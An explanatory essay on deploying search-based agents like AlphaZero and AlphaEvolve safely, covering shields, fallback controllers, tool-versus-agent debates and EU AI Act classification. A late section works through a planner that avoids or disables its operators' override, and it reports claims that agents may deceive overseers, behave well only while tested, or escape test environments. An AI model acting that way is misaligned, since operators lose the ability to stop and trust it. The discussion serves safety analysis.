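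In another respect, a radar is easier to attack than a Go program, because an enemy can use jamming or decoys to make the agent start its search from false information. KataGo's adversary could only make legal moves, and KataGo always received the correct board position.

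## Is handing over a design safer than acting directly?

Handing over a finished design is usually safer than letting an agent act on a running system, because people can test the design before anyone depends on it. The advantage is largest when the tests cover every case. It shrinks when millions of people use the design, or when the design itself makes decisions, like the short scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve wrote for Google's data centres.

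The table compares three forms of deployment. MuZero-RC is an example of the policy-only form, because it didn't search while it encoded videos. The best-documented agents that search while they act are the ones on simulated power grids.

| | Artifact-producing | Policy-only | Searching online |
|---|---|---|---|
| When can people inspect the output? | Before anyone uses it | Usually after it takes effect | Usually after it takes effect, though the search also shows the results it predicts |
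| How fast do errors take effect? | Only after release, which can take days for software and years for a chip | At once | At once |
| Can people undo them? | In software, by updating every copy; in a chip, hardly ever | Switching the agent off stops new errors, but past effects may remain | As for policy-only |
| How far do they spread? | To every copy | To every system that runs the network | To every system that runs the agent |
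| Does the output change what the agent sees next? | No | Yes | Yes |

These categories overlap. A trained policy network is also a finished object that engineers can test for as long as they like before connecting it to anything. But nobody can read its millions of parameters as they would read a short program, and it keeps making decisions after the tests end. An agent that searches online is even harder to test, because its choices also depend on its simulator or learned model and on how much time it has to search. However, it can account for a new limit without retraining.

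### Checks before release

AlphaTensor's matrix multiplication methods are the best case for handing over a design. The tensor for 4×4 matrices has 4,096 cells. To check the method with 47 multiplications, a program adds up 47 numbers for each cell and compares the total with the cell's correct value, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. The check is equally reliable whether the method came from a search agent, a language model or a person.

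Few designs allow such a complete check. When AlphaEvolve rewrote the code for a central calculation in language models, Novikov and colleagues compared every version with the original on random inputs. Random tests easily miss rare faults. For example, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing a fault that affects one input in a million. Human experts therefore also confirmed that the final version, which ran 32% faster, was correct for all possible inputs.

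Engineers can also limit what a design can change. AlphaEvolve wrote another rule that decides how to split a large matrix multiplication into pieces that suit the chip. A bad split slows the calculation but leaves the answer correct. Novikov and colleagues developed the rule on half of a set of matrix sizes and tested it on the other half. The rule made the calculation 23% faster on average and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

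Chip designs go through sign-off, a final set of checks on timing, manufacturing rules and whether the layout still matches the intended circuit. These checks can stop a faulty design from being manufactured. They won't reject a layout just because another would have used less wire, so a misleading proxy cost can still lead to a worse chip.

AlphaEvolve's changes to circuits also had to pass verification. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that one of its circuits had gone into Google's next generation of TPUs. Google's Jeff Dean described the design as "so counterintuitive yet efficient". Engineers can't rely much on experience to judge a circuit like that, so their confidence has to come mostly from the verification tools.

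### Flaws that outlast the agent

A flaw that gets through the checks can spread much further than one agent's bad decision. Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that millions of developers and companies had started using AlphaDev's sorting and hashing code, and that computers sort, store and retrieve data this way trillions of times a day. A flaw that affected one call in a billion would cause 1,000 errors in a trillion calls.

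Such a flaw could also last for years. LLVM's library still contains AlphaDev's swap move from 2022. The library's developers can correct their copy quickly, but programs that contain an older copy keep the flaw until someone updates them. Nobody can update the silicon in a finished chip, although software can sometimes avoid the faulty part.

By contrast, an online agent's mistakes take effect immediately, but operators can switch it off. Whether this is safer than handing over a design depends on how much damage the agent does before they notice. A video encoder that wastes bits for an hour does little harm, whereas a grid controller could cause a blackout in minutes.

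### The scheduling rule in Google's data centres

Borg, Google's scheduler, has to find machines with enough processing power and memory for each job. If a machine runs out of one resource, whatever remains of the other is *stranded*, because no new job can use it. AlphaEvolve produced a rule that gives each possible machine a score:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, though it also considers other objectives. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes (GB) of memory:

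| Machine | Free before the job | c | m | Score | Free after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.50 | 6 cores, 24 GB |
| B | 4 cores, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 | 2 cores, 8 GB |
| C | 4 cores, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.25 | −3.25 | 2 cores, 24 GB |
| D | 2 cores, 16 GB | 1 | 0.5 | −4.00 | 0 cores, 8 GB |
| E | 2 cores, 8 GB | 1 | 1 | −4.00 | Nothing |

The last two terms, m/c and c/m, add up to 2 when the job takes equal shares of both resources and to more than 2 when it doesn't. They lower the score of machine C, which has plenty of memory but few cores. The first two terms favour machines with more room, so A ranks above B.

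Because the rule is short, an engineer can find its oddities without running it. Machine E would be a perfect fit, yet it gets the same score as D, where the job would strand 8 GB of memory. A job that requested no memory would make the rule divide by zero, unless other code prevents this. The odd score for E may not matter with Google's usual mix of jobs, but engineers know what to test. They couldn't find such cases just by looking at a neural network's weights.

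Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers stranded computing resources amounting to an average of 0.7% of the total across all of Google's data centres. The rule had been in use for more than a year when they announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The 0.7% isn't comparable with the "up to 19%" from the earlier AlphaZero trials, because that figure was a reduction in underused hardware.

The rule outperformed the deep reinforcement learning approach that Google rejected, and was also easier to understand, predict and deploy. Novikov and colleagues call these qualities essential for such an important system. Google didn't have to give up performance to get them, so its choice doesn't show how much it would have given up.

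The rule is an artifact, but it behaves much like an online agent because it influences decisions as jobs arrive, and each placement changes the free resources it scores next. A bad rule could therefore waste capacity across every data centre at once.

Borg first finds the machines that can run a job and gives the rule only those, which limits the damage the rule can do. Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction". The phrase covers only whether a job fits, and the rule could still leave resources stranded. Google could have put the same restriction on a neural network that ranked the machines, so this protection doesn't come from handing over a design. A written rule does help in another way, because engineers can read it and work out how it will treat any job.

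### Blocking unsafe actions

For an agent that chooses its own actions, the simplest protection is to remove unsafe ones from its list, as AlphaZero does with illegal moves. A *shield* is a separate program that checks each action before it takes effect and replaces it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe both methods. If the agent proposes action a, the shield follows this rule:

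- If every state that a could lead to is in W, carry out a.
- Otherwise, carry out another action that meets this condition.

W is the set of states from which the controller can stay within its limits whatever the environment does. To calculate W, a program solves a game in which the environment is the opponent and the controller loses if it ever breaks a limit.

The example is a hot-water tank that must never run dry or reach 100 litres. The agent opens and closes a valve to save heating energy. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To reduce wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

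Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before the agent can close it again. From 93 litres, the level can reach at most 99, which is safe, but from 94 it could reach 100, so the shield blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. Near the bottom, closing the valve could lower the level by 3 litres before the agent can reopen it, so the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

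The game for this tank has only 602 states, and engineers can build the shield without knowing how the water level affects energy use. The agent learns that itself. But the engineers need correct limits on the flow. If 3 litres per second could flow in, the shield would still let the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and the level might reach 102.

An agent can also give the shield a ranking of actions instead of one choice, and the shield then takes the highest-ranked safe action. This would suit AlphaZero-style search, which already ranks moves by visit count. Excluding unsafe actions throughout the search tree would probably be better still, because otherwise the search may choose a plan that depends on a later action the shield will block.

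Removing too many actions can make an agent less safe. Zetto and colleagues found in tests on a small simulated grid that the agent learned fastest and most reliably when they removed only redundant actions, which left 203 actions. Stricter filters left 142 or 82. The researchers suggest that these filters removed unusual connections that the agent needed during severe congestion.

### What shields achieve and what they cost

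Researchers have tested shields on aircraft, simulated drones and small control problems. None of the tests described here used AlphaZero- or MuZero-style search, so they are only indirect evidence about search agents.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic test, which installed a shield on a modified F-16 fighter jet. In 14 scenarios over five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force. The shield continually predicted what would happen if it began a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. As the predicted safety margin shrank, it mixed more of the backup's commands with the pilot's.

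The aircraft stayed between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and never crossed the airspace boundary. It exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the shield limited only the commands and the aircraft didn't follow them exactly. The shield also restricted the pilot more than necessary by intervening well above the minimum altitude. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this motion by giving the shield more control, but they wanted the pilot to keep some.

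A shield can also have almost no effect. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, simulated about 65 delivery drones that adjusted their speed to stay at least 100 metres apart. The drones used a trained policy network, and false satellite-navigation data made other drones seem safer than they were. The researchers calculated the most dangerous positions and speeds consistent with the data, then used them in two ways:

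- An *action filter* blocked speed changes that looked unsafe in the worst case.
- An *observation filter* gave the worst case to the policy network as its input and left the choice of speed to the network.

The action filter did not measurably change how often drones came too close. The observation filter reduced the average from 0.24 to 0.02 times per run. Zongo and Wei explain that the action filter looked only one second ahead, while the policy had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps, so blocking one step could disrupt a good plan. The water-tank shield avoids this short-sightedness because its calculation covers everything that could happen later.

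The observation filter also had drawbacks. When navigation was accurate, it raised close encounters from 0.02 to 0.08 per run, because the drones reacted to dangers that weren't there. It offers no guarantee of its own, since it relies on the policy to respond well. Zongo and Wei note that regulators who require proof that a system stays within a limit might still prefer an action filter.

In other cases, a shield improves performance. *Aero-VPA* (2026), a project on fast drone flight, reports that one version of its controller completed 7 of 36 missions without a shield, and 6 when the researchers repeated the test. With a shield, it completed 20 and 19. A likely reason is that a drone can't complete a mission after a crash, so preventing crashes also helps it complete more missions.

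*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) measured the trade-off on small control problems. It compared a shielded agent with two methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, that train an agent to respect limits but don't block its actions. Each cell gives the average reward, followed by the probability of staying safe:

| Task | Shielded agent | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
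|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 200.0; 1.000 | 200.0; 1.000 | 188.0; 0.910 |
| Cartpole, second version | 30.7; 1.000 | 152.0; 0.980 | 171.0; 0.811 |
| Mountain car | 91.3; 1.000 | −30.4; 0.995 | 73.2; 0.884 |

The shield did not reduce reward on the first task, and the shielded agent had the highest reward on the third. On the second, the shielded agent earned only a fifth as much reward as CPO, but the chance of failure fell from 2% to zero in the tests. At those rates, the shield would be worthwhile only if avoiding one failure were worth more than about 6,000 points, the total reward from 40 average CPO runs. Avoiding a failure would easily be worth that much in a passenger aircraft, but not in a video encoder. The paper also reports that performance depends heavily on the backup controller, since the shield can allow only states from which the backup can recover.

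Agents usually do better if they train with the shield they will use. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found this on problems including cruise control and an oil pump. An agent trained without a shield may learn a strategy that depends on unsafe actions, which can then fail when the shield blocks them. For the same reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the network that estimates future reward on the action carried out, rather than only on the one the agent proposed.

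*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) tests a safety filter on a drone in a maze. A network trained with the filter completed the route, but when the researchers added the filter to a network trained without it, the drone stopped partway. With untrained networks, every unfiltered flight hit a wall. Adding the filter kept the drone from touching the walls, but it never reached a goal.

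### Fallback controllers and removed access

A shield may replace only one action, whereas a fallback controller can take over completely. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one common version, the Simplex architecture, which combines a high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one that takes over when safety is at risk. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) applies the idea to satellites. Safe commands from a neural network pass through unchanged, and the researchers added several levels of backup so that an unsafe command doesn't have to end the mission.

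Many systems that search agents might control already have a conventional controller that could serve as a fallback. Google's video encoder can choose its own compression settings, and grid operators can pay power plants to change their output. For grids, Zetto and colleagues recommend switching as the first response and these payments as the fallback.

The fallback has to take over while it can still succeed. If a video agent has used nearly all its bits before the last scene, the ordinary encoder that takes over can't get them back. A grid controller that waits until several lines have failed may have no good options left.

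Engineers therefore need a warning before performance collapses. An agent's own confidence is a poor warning, since KataGo often predicted a win until just before it lost a large group of stones. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes "watchdogs" that examine activity inside a neural network to predict how well the network will perform. Engineers fit one of these watchdogs, BetterNet, to simulation data before flight, so its predictions may be less reliable in situations the simulator leaves out.

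A stronger protection is to give the agent no access to equipment it doesn't need, as the Air Force did when it blocked ARTUµ from the U-2's other subsystems. Engineers then don't have to predict which commands to that equipment would be dangerous, because the agent can't send any. But this doesn't prevent bad decisions within the agent's own task, such as pointing the radar in the wrong direction.

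### Staged release

Engineers can also increase an agent's responsibilities gradually. A grid agent could start in a simulator, then recommend changes to operators, and later make some changes itself. Engineers can deploy a software design to a few machines before the rest. Chip designs offer fewer chances for gradual rollout because even a small test batch is slow and expensive to manufacture.

Google tested AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule in a simulator built from past workloads, then on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve hadn't used. Novikov and colleagues write that Google then introduced the rule across all its data centres, where measurements confirmed the simulator's results. They don't mention first trying it on a small share of the machines, which would have limited the damage if the simulator had been wrong.

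Small trials can reveal common problems but often miss rare ones. If an agent makes 3,000 independent decisions without a failure, engineers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 decisions. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in a million, they would need about three million decisions without a failure. Both estimates apply only to conditions like those in the trial.

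## What changes for safety when the same agent gets a new domain?

A Go program can't hurt anyone, however it plays. The same search and training code could choose which lines to connect on a power grid, where a few bad choices might black out a city. The algorithm is the same in both cases, so the danger must come from the system engineers use it to control.

### What a domain swap changes

In any domain, a search agent chooses from a fixed set of actions. A Go program can only place a stone or pass, and the grid agent that Dorfer and colleagues trained could only change connections. Neither can send an email or rent a server, and neither has general knowledge, since one learned from board positions and the other from a simulated grid.

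These limits rule out much of what worries people about language-model agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. A search agent couldn't consider such a plan unless its available actions included one that reached outside the test environment.

Other things change a great deal:

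| | Go program | Agent that switches a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a bad move | A lost game | An overloaded line or a blackout |
| Undoing it | Start a new game | Operators can restore power, but not everything the outage damaged |
| People involved | An opponent who can only make legal moves | Operators, power-plant owners and customers, who all react |
| Source of the score | The exact board position | Meters on the lines |

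In Go, a move can change the score only by changing the game itself. In a physical system, the score is usually computed from sensor readings, and an action may affect the sensor more than the thing it measures. Suppose an agent controls ten fans in a server room and is rewarded for keeping a thermometer at 22 °C with as little electricity as possible. If one fan blows directly on the thermometer, running only that fan might keep the reading at 22 °C while the far end of the room overheats. The agent can find this plan without any knowledge of thermometers, as long as its simulator or learned model correctly predicts that the reading will stay at 22 °C.

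### Three kinds of narrowness

People often call game-playing agents safe because they are narrow. "Narrow" can mean that an agent deals with one subject, that its actions can affect little, or that it isn't very capable. Changing one of these properties while keeping the other two fixed shows how much that property contributes to safety.

The earlier game of packing four jobs onto two machines can become a power grid problem if we change only the subject. The machines become two transformers that can each supply 8 megawatts, and the jobs become four neighbourhoods that need 3, 3, 4 and 5 megawatts. The states, moves, rules and reward are numerically identical, so engineers could even reuse the trained weights. If the agent makes the greedy mistake of putting both 3s together, the last job fits nowhere. In the data centre, this means a computing job has to wait, while on the grid it means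 thousands of homes have no power. Both agents are equally narrow in subject, so this kind of narrowness doesn't make an agent safe, though it does limit the kinds of harm the agent can cause.

If the transformers and the trained agent stay the same, but the agent shows its plan to an operator instead of moving the switches, only the reach of its actions changes. The operator can see that the plan leaves one neighbourhood without power and try another arrangement. This protection still works with 50 neighbourhoods because checking that a plan fits the transformers takes only addition, even though finding the best plan is hard. The protection is much weaker when checking a plan is as hard as making one.

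The number of actions an agent can take is a poor guide to how much those actions can affect the world. AlphaTensor had far more possible moves than a Go program, but each one only changed numbers in memory, while a single switch with two positions could cut off a hospital.

Advice can also have far-reaching effects if enough people follow it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze only list routes, but many drivers follow them and change the traffic. Suppose a main road takes 30 minutes, and a side street takes 15 minutes plus 0.3 minutes for every car that uses it. An app that treats the side street as empty recommends it to 100 drivers and predicts a 15-minute trip. If they all follow the advice, the trip takes 45 minutes.

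Greater capability affects safety differently in different domains. A Go program becomes no more dangerous as it improves from beginner to superhuman strength. On a power grid, a weak agent can be more dangerous than a strong one. In tests by Dorfer and colleagues, the simulated grid ran longer when the program checked the policy network's suggestions one step ahead, even though the agent still only changed connections. Greater capability becomes dangerous when the score is wrong, because a stronger search finds more of the score's errors. It can also be dangerous when people might step in to stop a high-scoring plan.

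Of the three, limited reach gives the most dependable protection, as long as engineers count the effects that pass through people.

### Giving advice or taking action

The best-known proposal for limiting an AI's actions comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), which criticised a charity that worked on the risks of advanced AI. The charity seemed to assume that such an AI would have to be an agent. Karnofsky thought it could be a tool, like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the user the best one.

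Karnofsky describes both agents and tools as first calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool shows a person the calculation, including A's likely effects and other actions that score well. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can make the program display the calculation instead of carrying out the action.

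AlphaZero's search ends with a visit count for every move, and playing the most-visited move is a separate step. In their power grid demonstration, Dorfer and colleagues replaced that step with a ranked list of actions for the operator.

Karnofsky also answered the objection that a tool might take dangerous actions to collect data. The tool would treat its data set, D, as fixed and could recommend collecting more, and people could drop particular review steps once experience showed that these steps worked. This is harder with an agent that uses MuZero's learned model on a system with no simulator, because somebody has to try unfamiliar actions on the real equipment before the model can predict their results. The riskiest period may therefore come before the tool can give good advice.

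A stronger objection is that people may not check the advice properly. Gwern notes that a summary may leave out a plan's main drawback, and that people check less as they come to trust a tool more. *Tools versus agents* illustrates Karnofsky's idea with an easier case, in which an AI that has to prevent human suffering proposes two plans, killing everyone or curing all diseases, and anyone would know which to reject. A grid operator can rerun the load-flow calculation for one switching action, but may have to take a plan on trust if the case for it rests on thousands of simulated futures.

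*Tools want to become agents* suggests that when someone asks a tool for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources available, the best plan may be to let the tool act, since it is one of those resources. This is a reasonable concern about a language model, which can describe almost any plan, but not about AlphaTensor, which can only output three lists of numbers.

#### The pressure to remove people

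Gwern's main argument is that tools will lose out to agents even if tools are safer, partly because waiting for a person slows a tool down. If a person takes up half the time of each trading decision, speeding up the rest can't make the process more than twice as fast. Trading firms therefore keep people out of most decisions. But people may struggle to find a fault in such a fast system before the losses mount, and Gwern gives the trading firm Knight Capital as an example.

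Chess went through a similar change. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, more and more wins came from human errors, including clicking on the wrong square.

The strength of this pressure depends on how much speed matters. A five-minute review by a grid operator would take almost 180 times as long as the tree search, but operators usually have time for it, so removing the review would gain them little. Video compression is at the other extreme, because a person who took two seconds to approve the setting for each frame would need five minutes for a five-second clip.

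Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a program learns faster when it can choose what to try. One example is AlphaGo, which went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. But those games were simulated. AlphaTensor also learned by acting, and it produced formulas that anyone could check. Gwern's argument is therefore a good reason to let programs act during training, but only a weak reason to let them act on the world afterwards. The argument is stronger where no good simulator exists.

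#### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the assumption that advanced AI will resemble a single mind pursuing a goal. He points out that this picture began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. Drexler's alternative is a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task. Gwern summarises Drexler's economic claim as a prediction that narrow tools will win despite the benefits of agency.

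DeepMind's early transfers resemble this picture, since it trained separate systems for matrices, sorting and video. Systems built on general language models fit it less well. They made switching domains much easier, and one model can now serve many tasks, although each task may still have its own limits.

Even if Drexler is right about most AI, somebody could still build a dangerous agent. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that once people know how to build well-behaved AI from tools, they could probably use the same methods to build misaligned agents. It also quotes Drexler as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". The disagreement is therefore more about how much of the world's AI will be agents than about whether agents can be dangerous.

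### A planner that avoids its operators

Operators can usually stop an agent that acts directly, but an agent that predicts being stopped may plan to avoid it. Suppose an agent must choose between two plans for a 20-step run. Plan A earns a reward of 1 per step, but the operators have a 10% chance of ending the run after each step. Plan B earns 0.8 per step, and the operators never end the run.

Under plan A, the agent certainly earns the first point. It earns the second with probability 0.9, the third with probability 0.81, and so on. The expected total is

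1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁹ = (1 − 0.9²⁰) / 0.1 ≈ 8.8

Plan B is worth 20 × 0.8 = 16, so a planner whose simulator includes the overrides chooses B. If the simulator leaves them out, A appears to be worth 20 and the planner chooses A. The two plans are equally good when the chance of an override after each step is about 2.4%, so at 2% the planner would choose A even if it predicted the overrides correctly.

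The planner can avoid interruption without a survival instinct, because it only has to predict that the reward stops when the run does. If operators ended some of the recorded runs early, training will also fit MuZero's learned model to those endings, so nobody has to program the overrides into it.

Avoiding interruption can be good. Plan B might put less strain on the power lines, so that operators have no reason to step in. The agent would then have learned something useful from their overrides about what they want. But plan B might instead keep every line just below the level that triggers an alarm, so that operators never notice a risk they would have objected to. The rewards and probabilities could be the same in both cases, so the calculation can't distinguish a safer plan from one whose risk is better hidden.

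In plan C, the agent uses the first step to disable the override and then earns 1 in each of the remaining 19 steps.

| Plan | Value if the simulator includes overrides | Value if it leaves them out |
|---|---|---|
| A: earn 1 per step and risk an override | 8.8 | 20 |
| B: earn 0.8 per step with no risk | 16 | 16 |
| C: disable the override, then earn 1 per step | 19 | 19 |

Plan C, in which the agent disables the overrides, scores highest only if the simulator includes overrides. Without them in the simulator, disabling them just wastes a step, but the planner then predicts 20 for a plan that actually earns 8.8 and keeps choosing plans that operators tend to stop. It is more reliable to make plan C impossible, for instance by giving the agent no access to the equipment that stops it.

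Designers could also reward the agent for the steps it loses. Plan A loses about 11.2 of its 20 steps on average. A credit of 1 for each lost step makes A worth 20 again, and the planner no longer gains by disabling the override. But the credit has to be accurate. At 0.9 per lost step, A is worth 8.8 + 10.1 = 18.9, and plan C scores higher again. At 1.1, A is worth about 21.1, and the agent scores higher when operators stop it, which could reward it for provoking them.

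These numbers are invented to show the mechanism. They aren't evidence that the agents tested on YouTube, the U-2 or simulated grids avoid their operators, and they don't show how often a real agent would have an action like disabling the override.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) discuss future systems that would have such actions and that nobody could safely test. They argue that long-term planning agents in general, including those that don't use reinforcement learning, have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control. They expect tests of sufficiently capable agents to miss this tendency. For example, an agent that could recognise a test might score best by behaving well until the test ended. They therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the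 resources needed to build them.

AlphaZero also plans many moves ahead, so the proposal depends heavily on what "sufficiently capable" means. A superhuman chess agent still cannot deceive its operators, because it has no model of them and no action that affects them.

Training compute would also be an incomplete measure. AlphaGo Zero was far stronger with search than without it, so the same weights can be much more capable with more computing time per decision. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes basing regulation instead on the sequences of actions that an agent carries out autonomously. This would cover an agent that becomes dangerous only when it has a long time to search. But the length of the sequence isn't enough either, because a grid agent could cause a blackout with a single action, while a video agent does little harm by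 making about 150 choices without review in a five-second clip.

### Hazards in the whole installation

System safety engineers, for instance those who work on aircraft or chemical plants, look for hazards in the whole system because parts that all work as designed can still cause an accident together.

Suppose a data centre has two halls whose computers produce 100 kilowatts of heat in total, and each hall's cooling can remove up to 70 kilowatts. A scheduling agent saves electricity by moving most of the jobs into one hall, which then produces 90 kilowatts. The machines have room for the jobs, so the scheduler has broken none of its rules. The cooling agent responds correctly by running at full power, but the hall still overheats. Tests of either agent alone could easily miss the problem. Drexler's bounded services could fail in the same way, because a limit on each service doesn't necessarily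 limit what the services do together.

A safety engineer would start with the dangerous condition, an overheated hall, and work backwards to the decisions that could cause it. The engineer might then set a limit of 70 kilowatts on the jobs in each hall and add a separate switch that shuts down machines when they get too hot. These safeguards would work whether the scheduler was AlphaZero, a language model or a short handwritten rule.

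The same approach explains why ARTUµ's flight was riskier than the program's small set of actions suggests. The hazard came from giving ARTUµ sole control of a radar that the pilot also needed. Testing how well it found missile launchers wouldn't have revealed that hazard.

This method works best when engineers can list the dangerous conditions and the ways of reaching them. A strong search may find a way that nobody listed, as AlphaEvolve did with a checker that accepted almost identical points. Cohen and colleagues worry about a more extreme case, in which the agent's plans take the safeguards into account. If an agent has only a few possible actions, engineers can at least check what each one could do in the worst conditions, but they can't do that for a system that can write arbitrary code.

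### How EU law treats a new purpose

The European Union's AI Act classifies most systems by their use, so a new domain can bring new legal duties even if the algorithm stays the same. The Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in material such as the instructions for use (SpringLex, *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*).

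Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the purpose of a system already on the market or in service in a way that makes it high-risk. The company then takes on the provider's obligations, and the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system. Unless the original provider clearly specified in advance that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, it must still supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing.

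Many of the domain swaps described earlier would not fall under this rule. The U-2 team trained a new agent from a published algorithm, and a paper describing an algorithm isn't a system on the market. A European company that did the same for a power grid would be making a new system, so it would probably be the provider from the start. Either way, the duties fall on whoever chooses the new use, who is also best placed to know what the agent will control.

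CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to discern. Search agents should be easier to classify, because their available actions and reward show much of what they are for.

#### What counts as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. They include *safety components* in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples on both sides of the line:

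| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Analyses traffic without directly triggering changes |
| Digital infrastructure | Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicts the load on a network |
| Electricity | Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns | Warns the control centre of a likely outage so that operators can act |

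The traffic examples share a subject but differ in what the system can do, as in the earlier comparison between displaying a plan and moving the switches. The electricity examples are harder to tell apart because both systems only inform people. A grid agent that recommends switching actions could resemble either one.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, explain that a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity by reducing risks of physical harm to people or property. Systems that only improve efficiency or cost don't qualify. Assessors should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. A safety component is high-risk under this heading only if its user is an organisation that a member state has officially identified as critical.

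An agent that switches power lines to prevent overloads would probably meet the first condition. An agent that switches the same lines to save money is a harder case, because it could cause an overload by mistake but its purpose isn't to protect anything. The draft focuses on protective functions, although its discussion of a traffic-control system also covers accidents that a malfunction could cause. A company might therefore describe its grid agent as a cost-cutting tool and argue that the high-risk rules don't apply. That argument wouldn't work if the agent also had a direct protective function.

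The draft also tends to exclude harm that happens through other people's decisions. The Commission gives the example of a program that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. A bad forecast could mislead companies in the electricity market and affect the grid's stability, but the Commission says the program isn't high-risk because it has no direct link to the harm. Waze affects traffic in the same indirect way.

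#### When the rules apply

These duties have not yet taken effect. Under Article 113 of the Act, the main rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25, apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. The EU postponed the rules through amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says that one reason was a delay in writing technical standards. By then, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

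The Act also won't apply to high-risk infrastructure systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Giving an agent a new menu of actions, reward and weights would probably count as a significant change. But an agent that already recommends switching actions might need only a few new lines of code to carry them out, and regulators will have to decide whether that counts too.
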